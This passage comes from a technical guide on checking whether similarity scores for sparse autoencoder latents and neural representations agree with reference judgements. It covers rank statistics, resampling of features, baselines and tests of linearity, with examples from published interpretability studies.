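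Participants found the right outlier in 85.6% of cases, and the embeddings found it in over 97%. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that foundation models might detect such differences better than humans, though they add that people on Mechanical Turk tend to rush. The task is also easy for the embeddings, because two of the three sets come from the same neuron and only need to be more similar to each other than to a set from a random other neuron. Success is therefore weak evidence about whether the score can rank two different neurons that both resemble a third, which a nearest-neighbour search requires.

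These figures also show that a noisy reference can hide how accurate a method is. Here the true outlier is known. If it weren't, and we graded the embeddings on agreement with participants, who are right 85.6% of the time, a method that is right 97% of the time would score only about 83%, assuming independent mistakes. A perfect method would score 85.6%.

In this study, the score correlated well with perceived similarity, but it was worse than people's own ratings at identifying the tasks they would often get wrong. Dreyer and colleagues' explanation is that a task can also be hard because the two matching sets don't look much alike.

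#### The empty label as a zero point

With CLIP, SemanticLens can also compare a neuron with a text label. A raw cosine between text and images has no obvious zero, so Dreyer and colleagues subtract the neuron's cosine with an empty text template:

$$a(\text{label},j)=\cos(t_{\text{label}},v_j)-\cos(t_{\text{empty}},v_j)$$

where $t$ is a text embedding. Above zero, the label fits the neuron better than no label at all. For a single neuron, the subtraction can't change which label fits best, because the second term is the same for every label. It only determines whether the best label is good enough to use. When you search for the neuron that best fits a given label, the second term differs from neuron to neuron, so the order can change.

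Whether a neuron scores above zero depends on the list of labels. Some neurons that the ResNet50v2 classifier used to recognize oxen fitted no label on the list better than the empty one. On inspection, they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appeared in the training images of oxen. These neurons had a meaning, but they scored below zero because the list lacked the right label.

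#### What tuning with the measures gained

Dreyer and colleagues then used the measures to choose training settings, without further user studies. They trained small image classifiers on a subset of ImageNet and added a penalty on the size of activations in the second-to-last layer. The last column shows redundancy, which is each neuron's highest similarity to any other neuron, averaged over neurons. Values are percentages, without and with the penalty.

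| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Clarity rose by 9 to 15 points in all four networks, and redundancy fell in three. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised clarity by 4 to 5 points in the two VGG networks but also made them more redundant. It had little effect on the ResNets. Changes to data augmentation had no clear effect.

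These gains are in the measures. The user studies had tested ordinary pretrained ResNets, and the penalty changed the neurons substantially, so we can only assume that a 15-point rise in measured clarity makes a neuron any clearer to a person, let alone 15 points clearer.

### Human categories, descriptions and the model's own geometry

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares a similarity score with several references, including human category membership. The score is the Jaccard overlap between the sets of SAE latents active on each of two words, so it compares inputs rather than latents. Clusters built from the overlaps broadly followed human categories, though no better than clusters built from the model's ordinary activations.

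The other human reference was typicality, taken from classic psychology studies in which people rated how typical each member was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Bolik and colleagues ranked each category's members by their overlap with the category's name and compared that ranking with the human one. For Gemma 3 270M, the rank correlations fluctuated around zero in most categories. The overlaps agreed more closely, though not perfectly, with cosines between the model's activations.

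Cosines between the model's ordinary activations don't reproduce human typicality either, so the information may already have been missing from the activations the SAE was trained on. Typicality is also an odd reference for a similarity score, because people rate how good an example of a bird a robin is, not how alike the words "robin" and "bird" are in the sentence "This is a robin."

Written descriptions of latents can substitute for human judgement at scale, since a language model can write thousands of them. Lin and colleagues compared neighbours by description with neighbours by decoder cosine for six latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One of the six fires on people named Robert. Its three listed neighbours by decoder cosine are a latent for smoking and its health effects, another "Robert" latent, and a latent for the word "once". Its three neighbours by description are the same second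 "Robert" latent and two latents for names of individuals. Across five of the six latents, including this one, the second "Robert" latent is the only neighbour that appears in both of a latent's lists.

Decoder cosine does badly here at matching latents by topic, but it does better than the descriptions at matching them by how much context they depend on. The "Robert" latent has a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, and its neighbours by decoder cosine have 1.00 to 1.81. The two latents for individuals' names have 3.62 and 4.76 bits, so they depend on much more of the surrounding text. Lin and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that two latents can both have the description "beauty" when one fires on the word and the other on a passage that describes something beautiful. Six latents are too few to estimate a general rate, and a poor description would also make neighbours look unrelated.

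### Effects under intervention

Unlike ratings, the effects of changing a latent's contribution have units, such as those of an output score, and a true zero, which means the change had no effect. The noise in these measurements comes from the sample of tokens, and running more tokens can reduce it.

However, units don't make effects on different features comparable. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. They studied triples of latents around layer 8 of Pythia 160M, each made up of one active before the layer, one in the output of the layer's MLP (its feed-forward part), and a target after the layer. On tokens where the first two were active, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and recorded the change in the target. Because some latents have much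 larger activations than others, they divided this change by the standard deviation of the target's activation and called the effect strong if the result was at least 2.

That unit makes the threshold for a strong effect much lower for rare latents. Suppose a target is either off or active at strength 1. If it fires on one token in ten, its standard deviation over all tokens is 0.3, and an effect must remove 60% of its activation to count as strong. If it fires on one token in a thousand, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and removing about 6% is enough. Ranking links by this measure could therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by the share of activation removed.

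Droste and colleagues found strong effects in 38,125 (14.5%) of the 262,735 triples that passed their frequency filters. In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither the earlier latent nor the MLP latent had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with the target. A cutoff of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1% of them. Among the 3,211 triples where the MLP latent did reach 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects. Decoder cosine is therefore decent evidence of a link when it is high, but poor evidence against one when it is low.

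Some of the misses are unavoidable. If a latent affects many targets whose decoder directions are perpendicular to each other, its squared cosines with them can't add up to more than 1, so at most two targets can reach a cosine of 0.7 and at most six can reach 0.4, however strong the effects are. A latent also doesn't have to resemble the targets it affects. The 88.0% is a good reason not to use decoder cosine to find links between layers, but it isn't evidence against using it to match latents between training runs.

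The result was weaker in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, where 53.6% of the strong triples had both cosines below 0.7. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples that their statistic ranked highest. A list of the same length, ranked by the cosine between MLP latent and target, would have included 68.2% of the strong triples.

### Planted features

In synthetic data, the researcher decides which features exist, so there are no raters to disagree. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a toy network that compresses 32 planted features into 8 dimensions. The network represented the 22 most important features, each with a known direction, and dropped the other 10. The paper then tested whether SAEs with 128 latents recovered those directions. The natural reference value is the exact cosine between a latent's decoder direction and the true direction. A feature counted as recovered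 if its best match had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90.

Training reintroduces noise. Across three seeds, an SAE that kept 6 latents active recovered an average of 53% of the features, with a standard deviation of 13 points. In a worse SAE, one borderline match passed or failed the threshold depending on whether the same software ran on Windows or Linux.

The audit compared decoder cosine with a causal reference, ablation specificity. To measure it, you activate one planted feature alone, remove its matched latent, and divide the drop in that feature's output by the average change in all the other outputs. A value of 1 means that the removal affected the target no more than it affected the other outputs on average. The audit measured this for all 22 features in a good SAE with 4 active latents and a degraded one with 13. The median was about 169 in the good SAE and exactly 0 in the degraded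 one. The correlation of 0.657 given earlier pools both SAEs and uses the logarithm of specificity. In a rerun that analysed them separately, the correlation was 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the degraded one, so the cosine was less informative for the SAE that most needed checking. The rerun's correlations also exclude latents that never fired, which are the worst failures.

In the degraded SAE, up to 17 of the 22 matched pairs (77%) had a latent that never fired. The abstract describes this as a share of recovered features, but at the degraded SAE's average recovery rate of 11%, only about two of the 22 would have passed the 0.90 threshold. In the rerun, the latent never fired for 3 of the 18 features the degraded SAE recovered, compared with 2 of 22 in the good SAE.

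All five of these had nearly perfect cosines, from 0.986 to 0.9998, and the same cause. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. For one such pair, the good SAE learned a single latent, which fired on every sample of one feature and never on the other. Because the matching used the absolute value of the cosine, it counted the latent as a match for both features. A signed cosine would have rejected all five matches, so the problem is less cosine similarity itself than taking its absolute value, which several of the seed studies also do.

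The never-firing matches also show that "effect under intervention" is too vague a reference, because the result depends on the intervention. Removing a latent that is already off changes nothing, so ablation specificity was 0. But when the audit forced the same latents on, with the sign reversed, the right feature's output rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other features' outputs. These latents are therefore very good for steering, although they are useless for monitoring because they never fire.

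Results on planted features may not carry over to real models. Bolik and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 70 known directions and found that, in wide enough SAEs, the set of latents active for two features together was close to the union of the sets active for each alone. In a language model, however, adding adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", switched off latents that had been active for the noun, even though the phrase still described a shovel.

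Without planted directions, the reference also becomes much noisier. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated its audit on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. It estimated each concept's direction as the difference between the average activations on eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only 7 concepts matched a latent, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those 7 latents never fired. With so few matches, the true share of matched latents that never fire could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 50%.

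### Which latents are redundant

Counting redundant features is a case where encoder and decoder cosines can give opposite answers. Suppose two latents have decoder directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1, with cosine $c$. To measure the first feature without interference from the second, the encoder needs a direction perpendicular to $d_2$. In the plane of the two directions, that is $d_1-c\,d_2$, and for the second latent it is $d_2-c\,d_1$. The cosine between these encoder directions is

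$$\frac{(d_1-c\,d_2)\cdot(d_2-c\,d_1)}{1-c^2}=\frac{-c+c^3}{1-c^2}=-c$$

Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.8 would thus have an encoder cosine of −0.8. A trained encoder may not remove all the interference, but the better it separates similar features, the less its directions resemble the features' own directions. If "redundant" means that two latents add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction, decoder cosine is the better score, and encoder cosine could rank the most redundant pairs last.

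If redundant means that you could delete one latent and lose nothing, the argument no longer works. An encoder that separates the two features represents two quantities that vary independently, and deleting either latent loses one of them. Conversely, two latents with the same encoder direction and threshold always fire together, so a single latent could replace them. If their decoder directions are perpendicular, decoder cosine would miss this redundancy. A better test for this second meaning is to delete one latent, adjust the other to replace it, and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

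### Writing the reference down

It is best to write down the reference before computing any scores, while you can't yet see which version would favour your metric. Start from the decision that the scores will inform. Suppose you want to replace each latent from one training run with a latent from another in ablation experiments. A usable statement, with the same measure of error as Li's study of matched latents, might read:

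For latent $j$ from run 1 and latent $k$ from run 2, we take 10,000 tokens on which $j$ is active. On these tokens, we record how the model's output changes when we remove $j$, and how it changes when we remove $k$ instead. The reference is the squared difference between the two changes, divided by the squared size of the change from removing $j$. A lower value means the latents are more alike. We will use the best $k$ for each $j$, so the score only needs to rank the candidates $k$ correctly for each fixed $j$ (anchored order).

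This resolves several problems in the studies above. It specifies removal, so a good result won't be mistaken for evidence about steering. Opposite changes give a large difference, so the sign matters. If $k$ never fires, the value is 1, the same as with no replacement, so the worst matches stay in the data. Dividing by the size of $j$'s own effect makes latents with large and small effects comparable. If you also want to accept or reject replacements, you need to add the largest error you would tolerate.

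The statement should also specify how you will choose the pairs. If you only test pairs with high decoder cosines, you can find out how many of them are good replacements, but not how many good replacements have low cosines. In Pythia, Droste and colleagues would have found the 70.2% but not the 88.0%. You can avoid this with a mixed sample, such as the ten candidates with the highest decoder cosine for each $j$, the ten with the highest activation overlap, and ten chosen at random. If you only used random pairs, nearly all would be unrelated, and you would learn little about how well the score tells close candidates apart.

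Finally, it helps to compute the reference twice, on separate halves of the tokens. The correlation between the halves shows how much agreement is possible. Without it, you can't tell whether a poor result is due to the score or the reference.

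## Testing whether a score ranks pairs correctly

After writing down the reference, you can compute it for a sample of pairs and check whether the score ranks them in the same order. The sample should cover the whole range of similarity, with extra pairs from the range where you will make decisions. You can then compute a statistic that suits the decision, with an uncertainty interval, and compare it with what a trivial score would achieve.

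### Which pairs to sample

The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of metric. Suppose 5% of all pairs are related, and a score ranks them in the correct order, above all the others. Differences in reference similarity among the unrelated pairs are small and due to noise, so the score orders those pairs at random. On a random sample of pairs, the Spearman correlation would be about $1-0.95^3=0.14$. If half of the sampled pairs were related, it would be about $1-0.5^3=0.88$. The score is the same in both cases, so a rank correlation means little unless you know how the researcher chose the pairs.

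One solution is to divide the scores of each metric you are comparing into bands and sample the same number of pairs from each band.

The sample should also include pairs where the decision is close. For a nearest-neighbour search, these are each feature's best few candidates. For a cutoff of 0.7, they are pairs that score between about 0.6 and 0.8. Reporting the statistic separately for these pairs is clearest. To get a figure for all pairs instead, you have to weight the sample. If you kept one in ten pairs from a band, each of them counts ten times.

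### Four statistics

Suppose latent A has three candidate matches and latent B has three others. Rank 1 is the most similar.

| Pair | Reference | Score | Rank by reference | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 3 | 5 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 6 | 6 |
| B1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 4 | 2 |
| B3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, it equals

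$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 14}{6\times 35}=0.6$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of all comparisons between two pairs that the score gets right, minus the share it gets wrong. Here the score gets 11 of the 15 comparisons right and 4 wrong, so $\tau=7/15$, or about 0.47. Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret than $\rho$, because without ties the share of correct comparisons is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 73% here. It is usually lower than $\rho$ on the same data, so one study's $\tau$ isn't comparable with another's $\rho$.

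All four errors are in comparisons between one of A's pairs and one of B's. The score is too high for B's candidates, but it ranks each latent's own candidates correctly. Triplet accuracy is the fraction of correct comparisons among pairs that share a feature, and here it is 6 out of 6. The score would be perfect for finding each latent's nearest neighbour but mediocre for listing the most similar pairs overall.

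The area under the ROC curve (AUC) suits references that only divide pairs into matches and non-matches. The curve plots the share of matches that score above a cutoff against the share of non-matches that do, as the cutoff varies. The AUC is the probability that a random match scores higher than a random non-match, with ties counted as half. If pairs with a reference similarity of at least 0.6 are matches, the matches score higher in 6 of the 9 comparisons, so the AUC is 0.67.

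| Statistic | Kind of order | In the example | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's $\rho$ | Global | 0.60 | 0 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | Global | 0.47 | 0 |
| Triplet accuracy | Anchored | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| AUC | Global, between matches and non-matches only | 0.67 | 0.5 |

You can turn the global statistics into anchored ones by computing them within each feature's list and averaging the results. In the example, they would all be 1.

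Ties are common with neural features. Latents that never fire on the same token all have a Jaccard overlap of exactly 0, for instance, and raters often use only a few values. For Spearman's $\rho$, tied pairs share the average of their ranks. For Kendall's $\tau$, the usual correction is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_s)(N-T_r)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of correct and wrong comparisons, $N$ is the number of all comparisons, and $T_s$ and $T_r$ are the numbers tied in the score and in the reference. If the reference in the example only said "match" or "non-match", it would tie 6 of the 15 comparisons, and $\tau_b$ would be $3/\sqrt{15\times 9}$, or about 0.26. Even a perfect score would only reach 0.77, whereas its AUC would be 1. AUC is therefore easier to interpret when the reference has two levels.

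### What Spearman adds to Pearson

Pearson correlation, like Spearman, doesn't change when you add a constant to every score or multiply every score by a positive number. So the reason people often give for choosing Spearman, that different metrics put their scores on different scales, isn't quite right. In the earlier five-pair example, Pearson correlation was equally high for a metric with good values and one with bad values.

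Unlike the Pearson correlation, Spearman's $\rho$ is also unaffected by curvature in the link function, as long as the function is increasing. This often makes little difference. If the reference is the square of the score and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Pearson correlation is still 0.97. If the reference is the eighth power of the score, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.71, while Spearman's $\rho$ remains 1 because the order is still perfect. A low Pearson correlation can therefore mean either a bad ranking or a good ranking with a strongly curved link. Computing both correlations helps to distinguish the two cases.

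### Pairs that share a feature

A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, but these aren't independent observations. Each feature appears in 99 pairs, so an oddity in one feature can affect all 99.

Suppose each score is the sum of two numbers, one for each feature in the pair, and each reference value is the sum of two other numbers, also one per feature, that are independent of the first two. The true correlation between scores and reference values is then zero. If the pairs were independent, the measured correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. But because pairs share features, it is approximately the correlation between the two sets of 100 numbers, which has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A confidence interval that treats the pairs as independent would be about seven times too narrow.

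The remedy is to resample features instead of pairs. With 100 features, each repetition draws 100 with replacement, forms the pairs among them, and recomputes the statistic. It leaves out any pair of two copies of the same feature, since their similarity is perfect by construction. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. For a nearest-neighbour search, each repetition resamples the anchors and keeps each anchor's whole list of candidates.

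Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare the distances between brain responses to different stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) reports simulations in which bootstrap tests that resampled the stimuli kept the false positive rate below the nominal 5%. Resampling both stimuli and people without a correction was valid but extremely conservative, so it would have missed many real differences. Resampling anchors and candidates at the same time could also make a test too conservative.

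The right unit to resample isn't always obvious. *Geometric Stability* (2026) bootstrapped an interval for the Spearman correlation between two measures of representations by resampling encoder configurations 10,000 times. Some of these configurations shared a base model. In a separate check with a mixed-effects model, the base model accounted for about 10% of the variance in one measure, and the relationship between the two measures remained close to zero. For SAE latents, the equivalent check is whether the results change between training runs.

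### A baseline to beat

A score can correlate well above zero with the reference for a trivial reason, such as how often latents fire. Frequent latents recur more often across training runs than rare ones. If the reference is also higher for frequent latents, a score could rank pairs fairly well just by reflecting firing frequency. A good baseline therefore ranks pairs by how close their firing rates are, or ranks each feature's candidates by frequency alone.

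One can compare a metric with the baseline by computing both statistics on the same resampled features and taking an interval for the difference. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is less informative, because a sample that is hard for the metric may also be hard for the baseline.

Controls can also show what a score fails to measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited metrics from SAEBench, a standard suite for evaluating SAEs. These metrics rank SAEs by quality rather than pairs of features by similarity, but the statistical problems are much the same. One metric, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier on a few latents and measures its accuracy. A good SAE scored 0.858. The same SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents scored 0.857, because the test uses only the encoder. An SAE with random weights, tuned to have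 as many active latents as the good one, scored 0.744. Without this random baseline, a score of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for that of a weak but useful SAE.

### Close pairs

Scores rank very different pairs more easily than close ones. Suppose a score is the reference plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the standard deviation of the reference in the sample is $\sigma$, the correlation is

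$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+0.1^2}}$$

For a broad sample with $\sigma=0.3$, this is 0.95. Among the best candidates for one feature, where $\sigma$ might be 0.05, it is 0.45. The errors are the same size in both samples, but in the second they are larger than most of the differences the score has to detect.

Chanin's audit found a similar drop when it compared how different SAEBench metrics ranked the same SAEs. The average Spearman correlation between metrics was a moderate 0.44 for four very different SAEs, which covered two architectures and two sparsity levels. It was 0.08 for four close variants of a single architecture that differed only in one training setting. The metrics therefore hardly agreed on the kind of small change that researchers usually want to evaluate.

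The two figures are rough because each correlation is based on only four SAEs. Two random rankings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time, so it isn't surprising that two versions of sparse probing had a correlation of −0.4 on the close variants. The averages are more reliable than a single correlation, but they cover different sets of metrics (30 for the first group and 17 for the second), and the close variants were trained on a fifth as much data.

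Low agreement could also mean that the variants have different strengths and no overall order of quality. But noise was clearly a large part of the problem. When Chanin trained each variant with three random seeds, only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants by more than chance would explain. Four of those seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations or preserves the model's output, rather than how useful the SAE's latents are.

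Noise in a metric also limits which differences are worth ranking. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE and calculated the smallest gap between two single runs that would be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is about 3.9 times the standard deviation $s$ of the five runs, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$ and five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. It was 0.008 for the most reliable version of sparse probing and 0.086 for one of the noisiest benchmarks. You can calculate the same threshold for any similarity score that depends on a sample of tokens by recomputing the score on fresh samples. If two candidates differ by less than the threshold, it is safer to treat them as tied.

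Adding extreme cases can make the ranking look better than it is. In one set of synthetic tests, the correlation between sparse probing and true quality was 0.68 when the panel included three deliberately degraded SAEs and a perfect one, but 0 among the five SAEs that Chanin had trained normally. Five is a very small sample, and Chanin attributes the zero to the way true quality rose and fell with sparsity. In the main panel, which had 35 normally trained SAEs, leaving out the extreme cases lowered the correlation only from 0.58 to 0.49.

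When a score is tested against human judgements, the result also depends on the type of comparison. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) collected people's odd-one-out choices for three types of image triplet. On triplets that tested the boundary between two classes, image classifiers and models trained on images with text agreed with the majority choice 82% to 94% of the time. When all three images came from broadly different categories, the tested models' accuracy was only 36% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. The three similarities within such a triplet may all be low and close together, which would make their order hard to get right.

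People also agreed less on these triplets. Agreement between participants was 62% for broadly different categories, 66% for fine distinctions within a category and 89% for class boundaries. A triplet accuracy of 60% would therefore be close to human agreement on the first type and far below it on the last. An average over all three types would depend mostly on how many of each the sample contained.

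### The top of the ranking

Rank correlations give the same weight to errors at the top of a list as to errors at the bottom. Suppose a score ranks 1,000 pairs perfectly except that it reverses the top ten. Spearman's $\rho$ is then 0.999998, yet the pair that should be first is tenth. If you use only the best match, you need a statistic that measures whether the score identifies it correctly.

The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of features for which the score and the reference give the same nearest neighbour. It treats all mistakes alike, so the average loss is worth reporting too. The loss for a feature is the reference similarity of its true nearest neighbour minus that of the candidate the score ranks first. If the true nearest neighbour has a reference similarity of 0.90, the loss is 0.02 for a candidate with 0.88 and 0.60 for one with 0.30.

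In Chanin's audit, one SAEBench metric ranked SAEs fairly well overall but misranked the best one. The metric, spurious correlation removal, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when you remove the latents most associated with it. Across 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data, its standard version had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with how well the SAEs recovered the true features. But a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35. Adding it and the three degraded SAEs to the panel left the correlation at 0.64, so the correlation did not reveal the error.

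Scores can also saturate near their maximum. In the same tests, sparse probing of single features with 16 latents had an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' true quality, measured by average cosine with the planted features, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Differences in the third decimal place of accuracy are unlikely to rank such SAEs reliably. Ranking errors among the highest scores do even more damage when a search repeatedly selects the top-scoring candidate.

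### Tests of whole-representation measures

Researchers have mostly used rank tests like these on measures of whole representations rather than single features. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran an influential early test in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They chose the most accurate representation in a collection as the anchor, because two weak models can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. For every other representation, they measured its distance from the anchor and the difference in accuracy, then computed the rank correlation between the two. This tests anchored order for a single anchor.

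They compared three measures. Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best rotation or reflection. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one representation match those in the other. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds the most correlated linear combinations of neurons and takes a weighted average of their correlations. The table shows Spearman correlations for language models. In the first two rows, accuracy is that of a simple classifier trained on the activations. In the other rows, accuracy is the model's own on unusual test data.

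| What varies | Test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

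CKA ranks first in the first row and last in the second, so the best measure depends on what varies. The drop from the top of the table to the bottom is much larger than the differences between measures. Judging by its Kendall's $\tau$, CKA got about 84% of comparisons right in the first row and 54% in the last.

One likely reason for the drop is a narrower range of accuracies. Ding and colleagues note that accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS but varied less on the antonym and number tests. They also suggest that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together may be harder to account for. No measure should be expected to reach a correlation of 1, because models that behave alike can have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey.

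They computed bootstrap intervals only for HANS, where the models differ in their fine-tuning seed, and found that PWCCA did better than Procrustes and Procrustes better than CKA at most layers. They left out intervals for the first two benchmarks because several representations come from the same training run and so are not independent. For the number test, they reported p-values that assume independence. Most were not significant, and they argued that properly correcting for dependence would tend to make the p-values even larger.

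*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures. The benchmark, which appeared at ICLR 2025, covers 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests compare representational similarity with differences in the models' accuracy or individual predictions. Three check whether measures can distinguish groups of models trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or data augmentation. The last checks whether nearby layers are more similar than distant ones.

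No measure was best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best overall measure for vision was the Jaccard overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two representations, which few researchers had used for this purpose. These rankings are ordinal, so they don't show how much worse the eighth measure is than the first.

The choice of reference also mattered. For ten language models that differed only in their training seed, CKA correlated at −0.06 with differences in accuracy but at 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities. Two models can have the same accuracy but disagree on many inputs, so accuracy is a rather crude reference.

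Simple baselines sometimes outperformed more complex metrics such as CKA. One baseline compares two models by the difference in their concentricity, which measures how closely a model's activations cluster around their average direction. In separating language models by the amount of label noise in their training, this baseline had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.96, while CKA had 0.59. A random score's AUPRC, unlike its AUC, equals the share of pairs that belong together, which is 0.44 for two groups of five models and 0.17 for five such groups. An AUPRC of 0.44 is therefore no better than chance with two groups but good with five.

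The significance threshold in ReSi is probably too low, because it doesn't account for pairs that share models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the published correlations start to count as significant at about 0.29, the 5% threshold for 45 independent pairs. If each model's own peculiarities determined the values, as in the example with sums, the threshold would be closer to the 0.65 that applies to ten independent points. In the results that the paper shows for one dataset and architecture per domain, the highest correlation in the two prediction tests is 0.63.

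Correlations are higher in a study with more varied models. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. For each dataset, they correlated the representational similarity of every pair of models with the similarity of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for representational similarity analysis (which correlates the distances between inputs in the two models), 0.30 for linear predictivity (how well one model's activations predict the other's) and 0.22 for canonical correlation analysis. They used Pearson correlation and list its assumption of linearity as a limitation, so some of these gaps may reflect nonlinear relationships rather than worse rankings.

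The 0.66 that Bo and colleagues found for CKA is much higher than the 0.30 to 0.36 in ReSi's vision example, or the 0.04 that Ding and colleagues found for image classifiers on corrupted images. The three studies used different references and statistics, but the range of models probably explains much of the gap. Bo and colleagues compared several architectures and included networks with random weights, which behave very differently from trained ones. The image classifiers in the other two results differed only in their training seed.

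The measures that agreed best with behaviour were also the best at separating trained from untrained networks. A trivial score that is 1 when two models are both trained or both untrained, and 0 otherwise, might therefore also correlate highly with behaviour. Repeating the analysis on the trained models alone would show how well the measures rank models that someone might have to choose between.

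## Testing whether a score's values can be trusted

The tests in this section use the same sample of pairs as the ranking tests. They start with interval validity, the weaker claim, because a score whose steps don't match the reference can't have absolute validity either.

### A curve against a straight line

We can test whether the link function is a straight line by fitting both a least-squares line and an isotonic regression to predict the reference from the score. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting function that never decreases.

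The usual algorithm for isotonic regression sorts the pairs by score and starts with each pair's own reference value as its prediction. Wherever a prediction is higher than the next one, the algorithm pools the two and predicts their average for both. It repeats this until no prediction is higher than the next. For metric B in the five-pair example, the reference values in order of score are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. Because 0.9 is higher than 0.7, the last two predictions both become 0.8.

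On the pairs used for fitting, the isotonic curve can't do worse than a rising line, because isotonic regression can fit any rising function, including a line. The comparison therefore needs held-out pairs. The safest approach is to split the features into two groups, fit on pairs within one group and evaluate on pairs within the other, so that no feature is used for both. Interval validity fails if the curve's held-out error is clearly lower than the line's, for example if a 95% interval for the difference, computed by resampling features, excludes zero.

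If the linear and isotonic fits have about equal errors, the link may be straight, or the sample may be too small to show the curvature. For example, the link in the idealised split-latent case is $g(s)=s^2$. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best line is $s-1/6$, which is off by 0.17 at both ends and by 0.08 in the middle. If noise in the reference has a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean squared error is 0.040 for the true curve and 0.046 for the line. An isotonic curve fitted to only a few dozen pairs is itself inexact and could easily have a larger error than the line. With thousands of pairs, even a trivial bend becomes statistically significant, so it helps to report the largest gap between the two fits as well.

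*Testing against a linear regression model using ideas from shape-restricted estimation* (Sen and Meyer, 2013) offers a formal test with a different alternative. A straight line is the only function that is both convex (bending upwards) and concave (bending downwards). The test fits the best convex curve and the best concave curve, and rejects the line if the better of the two reduces the squared error by more than chance would explain. The researcher doesn't have to choose how smooth the curves should be. In one of the paper's examples, a cubic that is neither convex nor concave, the test rejected the line 77% of the time with 50 points and 99% with 100. The test assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't when pairs share features. Using each feature in only one pair avoids this problem, but then 100 features give only 50 pairs.

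### From a straight line to equal values

If the line fits, you can test for absolute validity by checking whether its slope is 1 and its intercept is 0. The fitted lines for the two metrics in the five-pair example are

$$\text{A: } r=4.19s-3.20\qquad \text{B: } r=1.09s-0.05$$

Metric B is close to the target and metric A is nowhere near it.

Failing to reject a slope of 1 is weak evidence that the values are right. *Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT*, which compares two programs that measure blood flow, notes that this test can miss poor agreement when the data are widely scattered. It is better to choose a tolerance in advance, such as 0.05, and check that the confidence band around the fitted line stays within that tolerance of the diagonal over the range of scores you will use.

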